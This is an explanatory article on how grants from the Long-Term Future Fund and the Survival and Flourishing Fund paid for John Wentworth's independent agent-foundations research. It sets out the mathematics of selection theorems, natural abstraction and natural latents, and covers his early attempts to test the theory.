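# John Wentworth and the funding of long-term independent alignment research

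## The grants, the pay and the funders' reasons

John Wentworth researches the theory of agency and abstraction, which covers what makes a physical system count as having goals and how a mind comes to divide the world into things like trees, people and prices. He publishes mostly on the discussion site LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, under the account name johnswentworth. He has no post at a university or an AI company, and grants have paid for his work since late 2019. His record is therefore useful to funders of AI risk research who are debating whether to pay individuals for years at a time to do theory whose practical use, if any, may be far off.

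This kind of theory is usually called agent foundations. Researchers ask what agents, goals and concepts are, hoping to give people a sound basis for aligning AI (getting it to pursue what they actually want). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much to establish the subject, and its staff appear at several points in the history of Wentworth's funding.

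Most of the known funding came through two funds. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of the donation platform Effective Altruism Funds, pays individuals and small projects working on catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises panels of evaluators who recommend grants, mainly for the donor Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The two are not wholly separate, since the LTFF applied to the SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million in 2021.

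An independent researcher in this field is self-employed and lives on grants. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a post written to recruit others, Wentworth (2021) puts more weight on another sense of "independent", which is that researchers are given no template or agenda. They have to work out which problems matter and then persuade a funder that those problems do.

### The grants

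The first grant gave Wentworth $30,000 to build "a theory of abstraction for embedded agency". Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Oliver Habryka, then a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), wrote up the grant in a single paragraph (Habryka, 2019). The second grant, described in the LTFF's *May 2021* (2021), was $35,000 for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds will settle on largely the same high-level concepts. Later that year, the LTFF recommended a $50,000 grant for six months of general research. A private donor paid it because the managers thought such open-ended work might fall outside what a charity may fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*).

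The sums then rose. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list a one-year stipend of $180,000, and a third-party list of grants includes another $200,000 from the LTFF in July 2023. By 2025 the main funder had changed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $258,000 for Wentworth and $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell.

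| Date | Sum | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | Theory of abstraction for embedded agency | Habryka |
| April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | Long-Term Future Fund |
| Second half of 2021 | $50,000 | Six months of general research; a private donor paid | Bergal and colleagues, December 2021 |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | One year on applications of natural abstraction | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
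| July 2023 | $200,000 | LTFF grant | Third-party list of grants |
| 2025 | $258,000 | General support of research led by Wentworth | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | $230,000 | General support of research led by Lorell | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

Wentworth's own grants in the table total $753,000. The July 2023 entry is the least certain because it comes from a third-party list, which dates the 2022 grant to October, a month later than the LTFF's own table does. The list may be slightly wrong about other details too.

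The true total could well be higher. The LTFF lets grantees keep their grants out of its public reports, and 52 of them did so between January 2022 and April 2023. It also passes some applications to private donors. The table has no entries for 2020 or for the months between the end of the 2021 salary and September 2022, and there is a long gap before the 2025 round. It does not show who, if anyone, was paying him during those periods.

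The LTFF also funded people around Wentworth. In late 2021 it gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka admitted he knew little about Eziz and made the grant as a bet on Wentworth, whose work he considered among the most promising in alignment. By 2023 the fund was relying on Wentworth's opinion of other applicants. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, wrote that a $167,480 grant to a team of four looked a lot more exciting because of strong references from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, whose research the applicants planned to extend.

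### How the 2025 money divides

The SFF calls its method the S-Process, where the S stands for "simulation". For every application, each evaluator states how valuable additional money would be at each level of funding. Tallinn states in the same way how much he values deferring to each evaluator. Software calculates the resulting grants, the evaluators argue and revise their numbers, and Tallinn can make final adjustments. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025, six in the Main Track and three each in the Fairness and Freedom tracks. The SFF added a synthetic evaluator that averaged the views of all twelve with equal weight.

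Wentworth's $258,000 consisted of $120,000 from the Freedom Track, $108,000 from the Main Track and $30,000 from the synthetic average. For Lorell, the corresponding amounts were $110,000, $80,000 and $40,000. The Fairness Track contributed to neither. The track names are weak evidence of the funders' motives, because evaluators that year went well outside their own tracks.

The SFF designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator, and it warns readers not to treat the sums as the panel's average opinion. Wentworth's money came from two tracks, so at least two evaluators backed him. Evaluators who objected to a recommendation could have the SFF mark it with an asterisk, and neither Wentworth's nor Lorell's has one. Still, $258,000 was under one percent of the $34.33 million recommended in the round, and a grant of that size can go through while most of the panel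 has no strong view of the work.

Wentworth's $258,000 total includes a "speculation grant" of $200,000. The SFF awards such grants before a round finishes so that applicants do not have to wait for the result. If the final recommendation is larger, the SFF deducts the early grant from it, so Wentworth had $58,000 still to come. Lorell's speculation grant was $130,000.

Both researchers received the money through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. In this arrangement, a charity accepts a donation on behalf of someone who is not a charity. Habryka, who wrote up the first grant in 2019, is Lightcone's chief executive. The same few people appear repeatedly as evaluators, hosts and referees.

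### The reasons

In 2019 the case for funding Wentworth rested on other people's impressions of him. He had just attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a training programme for prospective researchers, where he proposed research directions that excited MIRI's staff. Habryka also had several strong testimonials from alignment researchers. He singled out Wentworth's public record of steadily posting ideas to the Alignment Forum, where several leading researchers had replied to them in substance. Wentworth's $30,000 grant was an ordinary size for that round. Daniel Demski received the same amount, also for agent foundations and also after time at MIRI's programmes.

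The managers were in unusual agreement about the 2021 grant. Of the six voting, four gave it the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who then worked at MIRI, wrote the justification, in which he made two separate arguments.

The first concerned the project. Hubinger thought that a better understanding of abstraction would help people see how AI models work internally. Hubinger also liked an earlier post, "Alignment By Default", in which Wentworth argued that there was a real chance a trained model would end up using roughly the concepts humans use. If so, alignment might be much easier than many researchers feared. But Hubinger did not expect the funded analysis to change their own view of that question much.

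Hubinger's second reason was that researchers who have done good work before should get "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas others do not yet value. Hubinger would therefore have supported the grant even without finding the current work exciting. Hubinger also cited the opinions of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, who were both keen for the work to continue, and argued that MIRI researchers were a good group to ask about agent foundations.

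The people who approved of Wentworth's work were the best able to follow it, but they had already decided that agent foundations was worth a career. Their approval is therefore good evidence that he was doing it well, but much weaker evidence that the LTFF should pay for it. Hubinger's tenure argument has a similar limit. It is a reason to keep funding someone whose past work was good, but it provides no way to judge whether that work was good when the results are theoretical and have not yet been applied. In practice, the managers relied on their own reading of the work and their colleagues' high opinion of it.

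Funders applied this principle to other researchers too. Hubinger used nearly the same words in the same round about Michael Cohen, another safety researcher, whose collaborator was asking for $3,273. In 2023 Habryka defended a $220,000 stipend for Alexander Turner despite disagreeing "pretty strongly" with the direction of Turner's research. Turner had got insight out of an approach that Habryka expected to be fruitless, and Habryka thought work that proves a grantmaker partly wrong was especially worth rewarding. Adam Gleave was more doubtful about long-term independent research. He wrote in 2021 that he set a fairly high bar for it, and others have since developed such doubts at length.

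By the end of 2021 the funders' reasons had shrunk to a few lines. Hubinger had been "consistently impressed" and now trusted Wentworth with open-ended research, for which the grant gave him six months. Bergal and colleagues said the reasons were brief because the fund was making more grants and its managers had less time for each. The $180,000 in 2022 is listed in one row of a table. The SFF published its 2025 sums without reasons for individual grants. The reasoning on record covers $115,000 of early money, while the two much larger grants that the funders' own documents confirm, $438,000 in total, came with a one-line description each.

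### The pay

In the 2021 post, Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year. The two grants from 2021, which total $85,000, probably account for most of that. However, the LTFF dated the second grant, a six-month salary, only to the second half of the year, so part of it may have fallen in 2022.

Caleb Parikh, the director of Effective Altruism Funds, described the LTFF's rule of thumb for pay in an appendix to the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues. A fund manager estimates what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place where they plan to work, and takes roughly 70% of that. If the applicant asked for close to that amount, the fund pays what they asked for. Otherwise, the manager considers changing the sum, and is more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Parikh argues that much lower pay would push good researchers into industry, where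 some could earn over $400,000 a year, while a discount saves money and deters people who want an easy income. The rule applies especially to new and unproven grantees, and a track record can change the figure.

Wentworth's $180,000 is 70% of an industry salary of about $257,000. That figure probably overstates the salary the managers had in mind, if they had one in mind, because Habryka held that self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration that an employer would otherwise handle. With that increase included, $180,000 corresponds to an industry salary of between $184,000 and $214,000. The late-2021 grant, at a rate of $100,000 a year, implies an industry salary of about $143,000 under the 70% rule without the increase.

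Wentworth's 2022 stipend was high for an LTFF grantee. In the same two months, the fund gave David Udell $100,000, Garrett Baker $96,000 and Brian Porter $60,000 for one year each, and Porter was only then moving from academic philosophy. Turner's $220,000, approved in April 2023, was higher than Wentworth's. The 2025 grant is harder to compare because the SFF gave it as general support for "research led by" Wentworth, with no stated term, and it may cover costs other than a salary.

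A commenter on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (2023), the version of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why the fund did not match academic pay rather than industry pay. One person replied that much of a professor's compensation is prestige and tenure, whereas the LTFF can offer only money. That is a fair correction to Hubinger's phrase, because Wentworth had a professor's freedom to choose topics but depended on a series of temporary grants.

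### The advice to newcomers

In the 2021 post, Wentworth describes this life as a very good one. A grant application took him about a day, and the answer came in roughly a month. (The LTFF's median response time over 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days.) He faced almost none of the paperwork and posturing that he blames on academia. Wentworth, who had never been to graduate school, left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and spent about a year trying different things before his first grant. He guessed that someone with the same background who already knew what they wanted to do might need only a few months.

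Wentworth's case for independence is that alignment researchers do not yet agree on how to frame the problem, let alone how to solve it, so the field needs people who are not committed to an existing organisation's approach. However, a researcher with an unfamiliar approach has to do a lot of work to explain the intuitions behind it in public, both to get useful criticism and to get paid.

Wentworth passed on Habryka's rough model of a successful application. The applicant usually has one of three things: an application that shows a real grasp of the alignment problem and an honest strategy, a reference from someone the managers trust, or online writing that shows the same grasp. The first is rare and newcomers seldom have the second, so Wentworth advised them to write. He suggested they start with two questions associated with the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important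 problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of applicants with clear answers got funded. He also advised newcomers to bring knowledge that others in the field lack. His own came from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

Wentworth's first grant followed this model closely, since he had references from MIRI and a body of posts that strangers had taken seriously. Under the model, the LTFF could check whether an applicant had a plausible account of why the work would matter. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth said he and Hubinger had compared notes on how each would judge applications. They expected to rank them quite differently but to mostly agree on which deserved any money, because with funds plentiful it made sense to back projects based on a view the evaluator thought probably wrong but still plausible.

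Readers in that discussion were mostly enthusiastic, but some added caveats from experience. One had taken up alignment as a hobby, hoping only to make minor contributions, and kept a full-time job throughout. The LTFF rejected this person's application, which was then passed to other funders, and one of them made an offer some months later. Another reader worried about people who long for the imagined life of an independent researcher and have no savings to fall back on if it fails. A third warned that good new ideas may attract little interest on the forum, whose regulars prefer certain problems and styles of work. A reader in France said that self-employment there makes it hard to rent a flat or get a loan, so it helps to have a nonprofit hold the grant and issue a proper contract. Wentworth told a reader planning an eight-week trial that 12 to 16 weeks would be more realistic.

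The funding part of Wentworth's 2021 advice has dated worst. He wrote then that the main funder complained of having too few good projects to spend on. At the end of 2022 the LTFF raised its bar to a level that 28% of its earlier grants from that year would not have met, and by mid-2023 it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the applications that still cleared the new bar. In the second half of 2021 it had accepted 54% of the applications that passed an initial screening. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 23.7% on the same measure. A newcomer who followed the 2021 advice two years later therefore had less than half the chance of success. If the July 2023 entry is right, Wentworth received his largest LTFF grant during this period.

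### Funding in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026 and scheduled its announcements across the autumn. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new platform, opened in July, where funders can share applications and evaluators. It takes applications from individuals as well as organisations. Each funder ranks projects and can defer to evaluators they trust. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, and none can veto another's grant.

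That last rule could matter a good deal for an agent foundations researcher, who would need to convince only one evaluator backed by funders. The evaluators for the first round included Habryka, Parikh and two senior figures from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both of Wentworth's earlier funders pledged money to the round. Tallinn pledged $10 million on condition that other funders matched it, and the LTFF pledged about $2 million. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and to announce recommendations by about October 23. As of early December 2026 there is no public record of a grant to Wentworth or Lorell from Lightcone Commons or from the SFF's 2026 round, so the 2025 grants are the latest known.

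## The mathematics the grants paid for

The grants paid for two connected lines of theory. In his work on selection theorems, Wentworth asks what internal structure a system must have if a process selected it for performing well. In his work on natural abstraction, he asks which concepts such a system will use to represent the world.

Both grew out of a puzzle that Wentworth encountered in biology and describes in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The bacterium E. coli swims towards sugar by tracking whether the concentration around it is rising or falling. Biologists talk about the cell as if it gathered information and pursued a goal, but they model it with equations for chemical reactions, and nobody knows how to identify a goal from those equations. Engineers have the same difficulty with a neural network, which is a very large collection of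 numbers.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, named the kind of result that might help. A selection theorem starts from a selection pressure, such as evolution, training or the pursuit of profit, and a broad class of environments. It then describes the structure of whatever does well there. For example, it might show that the survivors have goals of a certain mathematical form, or that they keep a model of their surroundings.

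The coherence theorems are well-known examples. Roughly, if no other strategy would do better across the board, an agent behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). Wentworth tried to apply this to financial markets. Economists had already proved that a market does not in general have a utility function, even though the theorems suggest that an efficient one should, since it is very hard to extract free money from it. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap one for the other depends on who grew richer in between. If the trades enriched someone who loves Apple, Apple shares cost more. Wentworth concluded that the theorems rely on an unstated assumption that an agent's preferences do not depend on its history.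 For agents with internal state, he replaced the single utility function with several, which the agent trades off against one another.

His most fully worked case concerns models of the world. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that observes a system's state and responds to it, where the state and the response together determine the outcome. They counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes gives different responses in the same state, and these lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state, and the simplest version of it also gives only one response. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the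 system.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense, since a regulator that copied its input to its output would count as one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds that a regulator that gave the same response in every state could count too. The original proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point to the many artificial-life systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

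Wentworth's repair gives the regulator its information in two stages and makes it store something in between. For example, a forecaster studies the weather data in the morning, writes a note and forgets everything else. In the afternoon someone offers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, at a price nobody could have predicted, and the forecaster must decide whether to buy it using only the note. Data that imply a 30% chance of rain require a different note from data that imply 40%, because at 35 cents the ticket is worth buying only if the chance is 40%. Two sets of data that both imply 30% can share a note. The shortest note that always allows the best decision therefore records only the probability of rain.

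The general theorem requires that the regulator make the best possible decisions, receive information in more than one part, and store as little as it can. The later information must also be able to create enough different problems that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different decisions in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the states of the system after seeing the early data. The regulator can write those probabilities in any reversible code.

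Wentworth measured a regulator's success by expected utility, whereas Conant and Ashby used predictability. He was unsure whether one of his intermediate results, for a regulator with imperfect knowledge, would hold under their standard. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, written during an LTFF-funded fellowship, later proved a version of their theorem for such a regulator.

The theorem does not carry over directly to trained networks, because training does not guarantee the best possible decisions, and certainly not the least possible storage. The result also depends on the range of tasks. If the ticket always cost 50 cents, the forecaster could write the same note on the 30% and 40% mornings. Wentworth told AXRP that a system can behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, so that what happens in between looks like noise. He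 conjectured that recognisable structure comes from some added pressure, such as a preference for solutions that still work when the data or the network's parameters change a little.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, credits Wentworth with this style of argument and drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Nayebi turns prediction into a series of bets. For example, an agent might have to bet in advance on whether an action will succeed more than 60 times in 100 attempts. Suppose the better side of a bet wins 75% of the time. An agent that wins 71.25% of the time, 5% less than the best achievable rate, must be picking the wrong side 7.5% of the time. An agent with small average losses over many such bets must therefore have implicit probabilities that are close to correct. Nayebi concludes that such an agent must have an approximate model of how actions change the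 world and, if it sees only part of its surroundings, a memory that works like a set of beliefs.

This is much closer to how real systems perform, since no real system is optimal. But an agent tested only on single attempts doesn't need an accurate model, and no theorem of this kind can show that an agent tracks a distinction its tasks never test. To apply the result to a particular network, one must first show that the network does well on a sufficiently demanding set of tasks.

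### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An agent that must have a world model could still build it from concepts no human would recognise. That would be a serious problem for alignment, because a designer who wants an AI to care about the things people care about, such as trees and other people, has to find those things in the AI's model. Wentworth hopes that the world itself favours certain concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), which introduces the project that the LTFF's $35,000 grant supported, divides this hope into three claims.

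The first claim is that a summary of one part of the world can capture what matters to distant parts. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. The second is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, and the third is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. Wentworth regarded the second claim as mainly something to prove mathematically, and the other two as empirical.

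The claims could fail separately. Physical systems might have neat summaries that an AI with enough computing power doesn't need. Minds might agree about gears and temperatures but not about love or humour, which may depend on how a particular kind of mind is built. A commenter on Wentworth's latest progress report raised the second possibility, which matters because concepts like love and humour are among those an aligned AI would most need to share.

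Wentworth's favourite evidence for convergence is how babies learn words. A million-bit image can take 2^1,000,000 forms, so a learner with no prior sense of what a concept looks like would need something like that many labelled examples to learn "apple". A baby needs only one or two, so it must have most of the concept before it hears the word. But a baby's brain is built like its parents', so this is better evidence that humans share a way of forming concepts than that an AI would share it.

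### Information at a distance

A gas in a box is Wentworth's standard example of a system with a natural summary. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If the factor were ten, an error in the tenth decimal place would reach the first after nine collisions. No real observer knows the starting conditions perfectly, so detailed knowledge of the molecules soon becomes useless. The collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, only these three quantities help anyone predict the gas. The same would be true for an alien or a superintelligence, since the loss of information happens in the gas.

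*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) extended this to any long chain of causes. In the children's game of Telephone, each player whispers a message to the next. If the message is a yes or no and each player gets it wrong 1% of the time, the last of 100 players has the original answer 57% of the time. With 300 players, this falls to 50.1%, hardly better than a guess. The only information that survives a long enough chain is what each step preserves almost perfectly.

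The proof uses the mutual information between the original message, M0, and the message after n steps, Mn. This measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It can never rise along the chain, because each player hears only the previous whisper, and it can never fall below zero. It must therefore level off, after which each step loses almost nothing. If a step loses exactly nothing, Mn and the next message must give the same probabilities for M0. Anyone could compute these probabilities from either message, and they contain everything either message reveals about the original. Wentworth calls this guaranteed agreement a deterministic constraint. In the gas, for example, the energy at one moment equals the energy at the next.

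The constraint may hold only in the limit, as Wentworth shows with pieces of string. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, with a random error of about 1 mm in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. Individual strings drift further from the original with each round, but information about its length survives in the average of the many strings, because their errors partly cancel and their number doubles each round. The rounds add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the variance of the average (the square of its typical error, in mm²). The total never exceeds 1, so the average stays within about 1 mm of the original length however many rounds there are.

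One reader of the post found the theorem close to a tautology. The conserved quantity in the proof is the full set of probabilities for the original message, and the theorem provides no method for finding something as simple as energy in an unfamiliar system. The proof also covered only the case where a step loses no information at all, whereas real systems approach that point gradually. Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* later gave a careful version for chains of variables with finitely many values. The theorem does not give the rate at which the rest of the information disappears, so it does not establish how far away is far enough. It also concerned messages rather than minds, and in 2022 Wentworth told AXRP that his mathematics did not yet explicitly address which agents would share an abstraction.

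### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell extended the mathematics to minds with their theory of natural latents. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Their predictions agree, but their latent variables may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that something in Bob's model corresponds to the bias in hers.

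Split the observations into two parts, X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, impose two conditions on a latent variable L:

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows L, the two parts carry no further information about each other: P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out L, so there are functions f and g with L = f(X1) = g(X2).

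A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent once you know its value, and that you can determine from any one of those parts. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. Two well-separated regions of the gas are almost independent given the temperature, and a thermometer in either region gives nearly the same reading.

The main theorem compares two latent variables. Suppose that L mediates between X1 and X2, and that M is redundant, so M = f(X1) = g(X2). Then M is a function of L. To prove it, fix any value of L. Given that value, X1 and X2 are independent, so f(X1) and g(X2) are independent too. But these are both M, so M is independent of itself. For any possible value m, the probability that M = m must then equal the probability that M = m and M = m, which independence turns into a square:

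P(M = m | L) = P(M = m | L)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value of L makes one value of M certain.

Suppose Alice has a natural latent and Bob has any latent variable that fully explains the connection between the two parts, X1 and X2. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's, however strange his model is. Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 trivially explains everything X1 and X2 share, or he could use X2. To be a function of Bob's latent whichever he chooses, Alice's must be computable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can translate the other's exactly.

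In this exact form, the theorem applies to almost nothing. Redundancy requires f(X1) and g(X2) to agree with certainty, and any measurement noise breaks that agreement. Two regions of a real gas are also never perfectly independent. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) said in *Natural Latents: The Math* that approximation had been a major missing piece of the earlier work, and their new framework supplied it.

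The approximate theorem measures errors in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that X1 and X2 still share up to ε bits of information given L, and that someone who sees only one of the two parts is left with up to δ bits of uncertainty about M. Then Wentworth and Lorell show that

H(M | L) ≤ ε + 2δ,

where H(M | L) is the uncertainty about M that remains for someone who knows L. The reasoning follows the exact proof. Given L, X1 shares at most ε bits with X2. M is almost a function of X1, so it can share at most ε + δ bits with X2. But X2 settles M except for another δ bits, and adding these gives the bound. Small errors in the assumptions therefore cause only small errors in the conclusion.

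For example, a coin lands heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.7, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it in two batches of 100, X1 and X2. The bias is the candidate natural latent. It mediates exactly, because the tosses are independent given the bias. It is also very nearly redundant. The expected number of heads in a batch is 30 or 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the dividing line of 50 heads is 4.4 standard deviations from either. A batch from the 0.3 coin reaches 50 heads about once in 45,000 tries. A typical batch of 30 heads favours the 0.3 coin by about 500 trillion to one.

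On average, a batch leaves about 0.00006 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about the bias. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the theorem guarantees that knowing it leaves at most about 0.00013 bits of uncertainty about the bias. The result is useless with batches of a single toss, because a natural latent has to be approximately recoverable from each part of the data. One toss leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so the bound becomes 1.76 bits, which is more than the original uncertainty.

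Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 tosses. The bias can't be determined exactly from any batch, so they use a coarser quantity, the median toss, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Two batches can have different medians when the coin is nearly fair, which leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty and gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Their general bound also grows with the number of parts, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate observations.

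The theorem's other assumptions limit what it can do for alignment. Alice and Bob have to divide the world into the same two parts, their predictions about those parts must match exactly, and Bob's latent must account for everything the two parts have in common. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell themselves identified the case where predictions agree only approximately as a weakness of the theory. A person's predictions and an advanced AI's would surely agree only approximately. Finally, if Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, then Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but the function that extracts it could be very hard to find or compute. An engineer looking for the concept of a tree inside a network would need to find that function.

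### What the theory still lacks

In *The Plan*, the latest of his yearly progress reports, Wentworth (2025) calls natural latents a major foothold on the problem, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. During 2025, however, he and Lorell shifted their main focus to finding the next foothold. He divides the missing work into the study of physical systems and of the minds that learn about them.

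In physics, natural latents may identify the variables for a high-level description, but they help little in finding the laws that connect those variables. For a gas, the theory can pick out pressure, volume and temperature, but it does not yield the gas law, under which pressure doubles if the volume halves at a fixed temperature. Wentworth wants general rules for deriving such laws efficiently from the low-level details, and a general way to write the laws down.

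Wentworth also asks which format suits a high-level description. He notes that many kinds of technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to charts of software dependencies, consist of boxes joined by lines, and asks whether anyone can prove that this format is always sufficient. One reader suggested that people draw such diagrams because human minds can follow only a few interacting causes at once. If so, the format partly reflects human limits, and an AI might have no use for it. Wentworth still lacks a way to generate realistic details from a summary, such as an arrangement of molecules in a small region of a gas, given its temperature and pressure.

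Wentworth considers the study of minds much less advanced. Ideally, a researcher could work out how training encodes the world's structure in a network without knowing that structure beforehand, and then extract natural abstractions from networks trained on images or video of real physical systems. Wentworth thinks this will probably require singular learning theory or something like it. Singular learning theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible parameter settings, but he adds that it does not explain how the network represents what it has learned, which is the central question.

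A commenter doubted that singular learning theory describes the right kind of learning. In its basic form, it models an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of the network at once, whereas real training moves through the settings in small steps. By the commenter's rough, untested estimate, finding a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place would take time exponential in 1,000. If training can assemble the solution from useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the exponent falls to about 50. What a network learns would then depend on which pieces are useful early in training, and two networks could learn different concepts from the same world.

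## Attempts to test the theory, and Wentworth's reports on productivity

Since 2021, Wentworth has tried several times to test whether different networks learn the same concepts, or to build a product that relies on the answer. The theory has done well in one simulated world and in a small image network. His attempts on more realistic systems have produced very little.

### The 2021 project

Wentworth gave himself six months to build the tools funded by the LTFF's second grant. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes his plan to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate which information in one part mattered far away, and check whether that information fitted into a short summary that people would recognise. He would then train networks on the simulations and see whether they learned the same summaries. The eventual goal was a "thermometer" for abstractions, a program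 that could find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form.

The first test went well. *Computing Natural Abstractions*, posted in April 2021, describes a simulated world of 50,000 variables spread over a plane, each a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise. Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables and calculated how each variable in one varied with each variable in the other. At most seven weighted sums, and probably about three, captured all the information the first neighbourhood contained about the second. When he replaced the second neighbourhood with a third, the two most important sums hardly changed (their correlations with the old ones were about 0.996).

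A neighbourhood affects the rest of the world only through its boundary, so the boundary variables always form a complete summary. But when Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, the boundary grew and the number of sums stayed the same. The short summary was therefore a real property of this world, not just the result of a small boundary. The world was still very simple, with no chaos and only linear relationships. In networks where any two variables were just a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and depended more on which distant neighbourhood he chose.

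Realistic systems were much harder because an exact calculation has to average over all possible values of the noise between two regions, which quickly becomes unmanageable. Even writing down the answer can be impossible. If each of 100 patches of wood in a chair can be in ten states, a table of all the combinations has 10^100 entries.

Wentworth hoped to avoid this by treating complicated systems as approximately linear over small ranges. He explains in his September 2021 report on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that the idea failed because of chaos. A linear approximation describes a system only near one of its states, but a chaotic system moves far from that state before coming back close to it. Its whole path determines which information survives, so nobody can work that out by examining a small region.

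Wentworth went back to theory and developed the Telephone Theorem during this period. He had the central idea early on but dropped it because it seemed to apply only to systems without randomness. Two and a half months later, while considering a diagram of nested layers around a system, he realised that it covered random systems too. The theorem was also attractive in practice because finding its constraints means solving equations, which is usually far easier than averaging over all the noise.

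In September 2021 Wentworth felt "very close" to a program that could take in a simulation and return its natural abstractions. That December, in the first version of *The Plan*, he hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. At the end of 2022 he reported that this "basically didn't happen"; the grant intended for tools had funded theorems instead.

### Cells and handwritten digits

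Wentworth had also run a small test on E. coli, the bacterium behind his original puzzle. He took a published set of equations for how the cell steers towards food and searched them for a simple probabilistic model of its surroundings. The 2023 version of *The Plan* reports that the answer was extremely unstable, because the equations left far too much freedom in how to read a model into them. The failure suggested that the usual definition of an agent leaves something out. Wentworth suspects the missing part is a requirement that the agent's variables correspond to real things around it.

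In 2022 he and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off following simple rules. According to that year's update of *The Plan*, this "basically did not work".

An experiment with small networks that turn a short list of numbers into an image of a handwritten digit went better. Wentworth calculated how each pixel would respond to a slight change in each number, and used this to find the main ways a given image could change. He then compared two networks at inputs where both produced roughly the same image, and found that the main ways it could change were largely the same in both. Separate patches of an image also depended mostly on the same few combinations of input numbers, and were roughly independent once he accounted for those, which is a local version of what the hypothesis predicts.

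Wentworth described this as rough testing and had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory. A reader also pointed out that networks with very different internals can produce the same pictures. The agreement therefore shows that both networks had learned how digits vary, but it is weak evidence that they represent this variation in the same way.

### The image editor and the fluid simulator

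By late 2023 natural latents had given the theory a way to handle approximation, and Wentworth decided it was time to cross what he calls the theory-practice gap, the distance between a mathematical result and a working method or product. He and Lorell chose to build an image editor. They planned to find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users change them directly. If natural latents match human concepts, these edits should feel like moving or altering the things in the picture.

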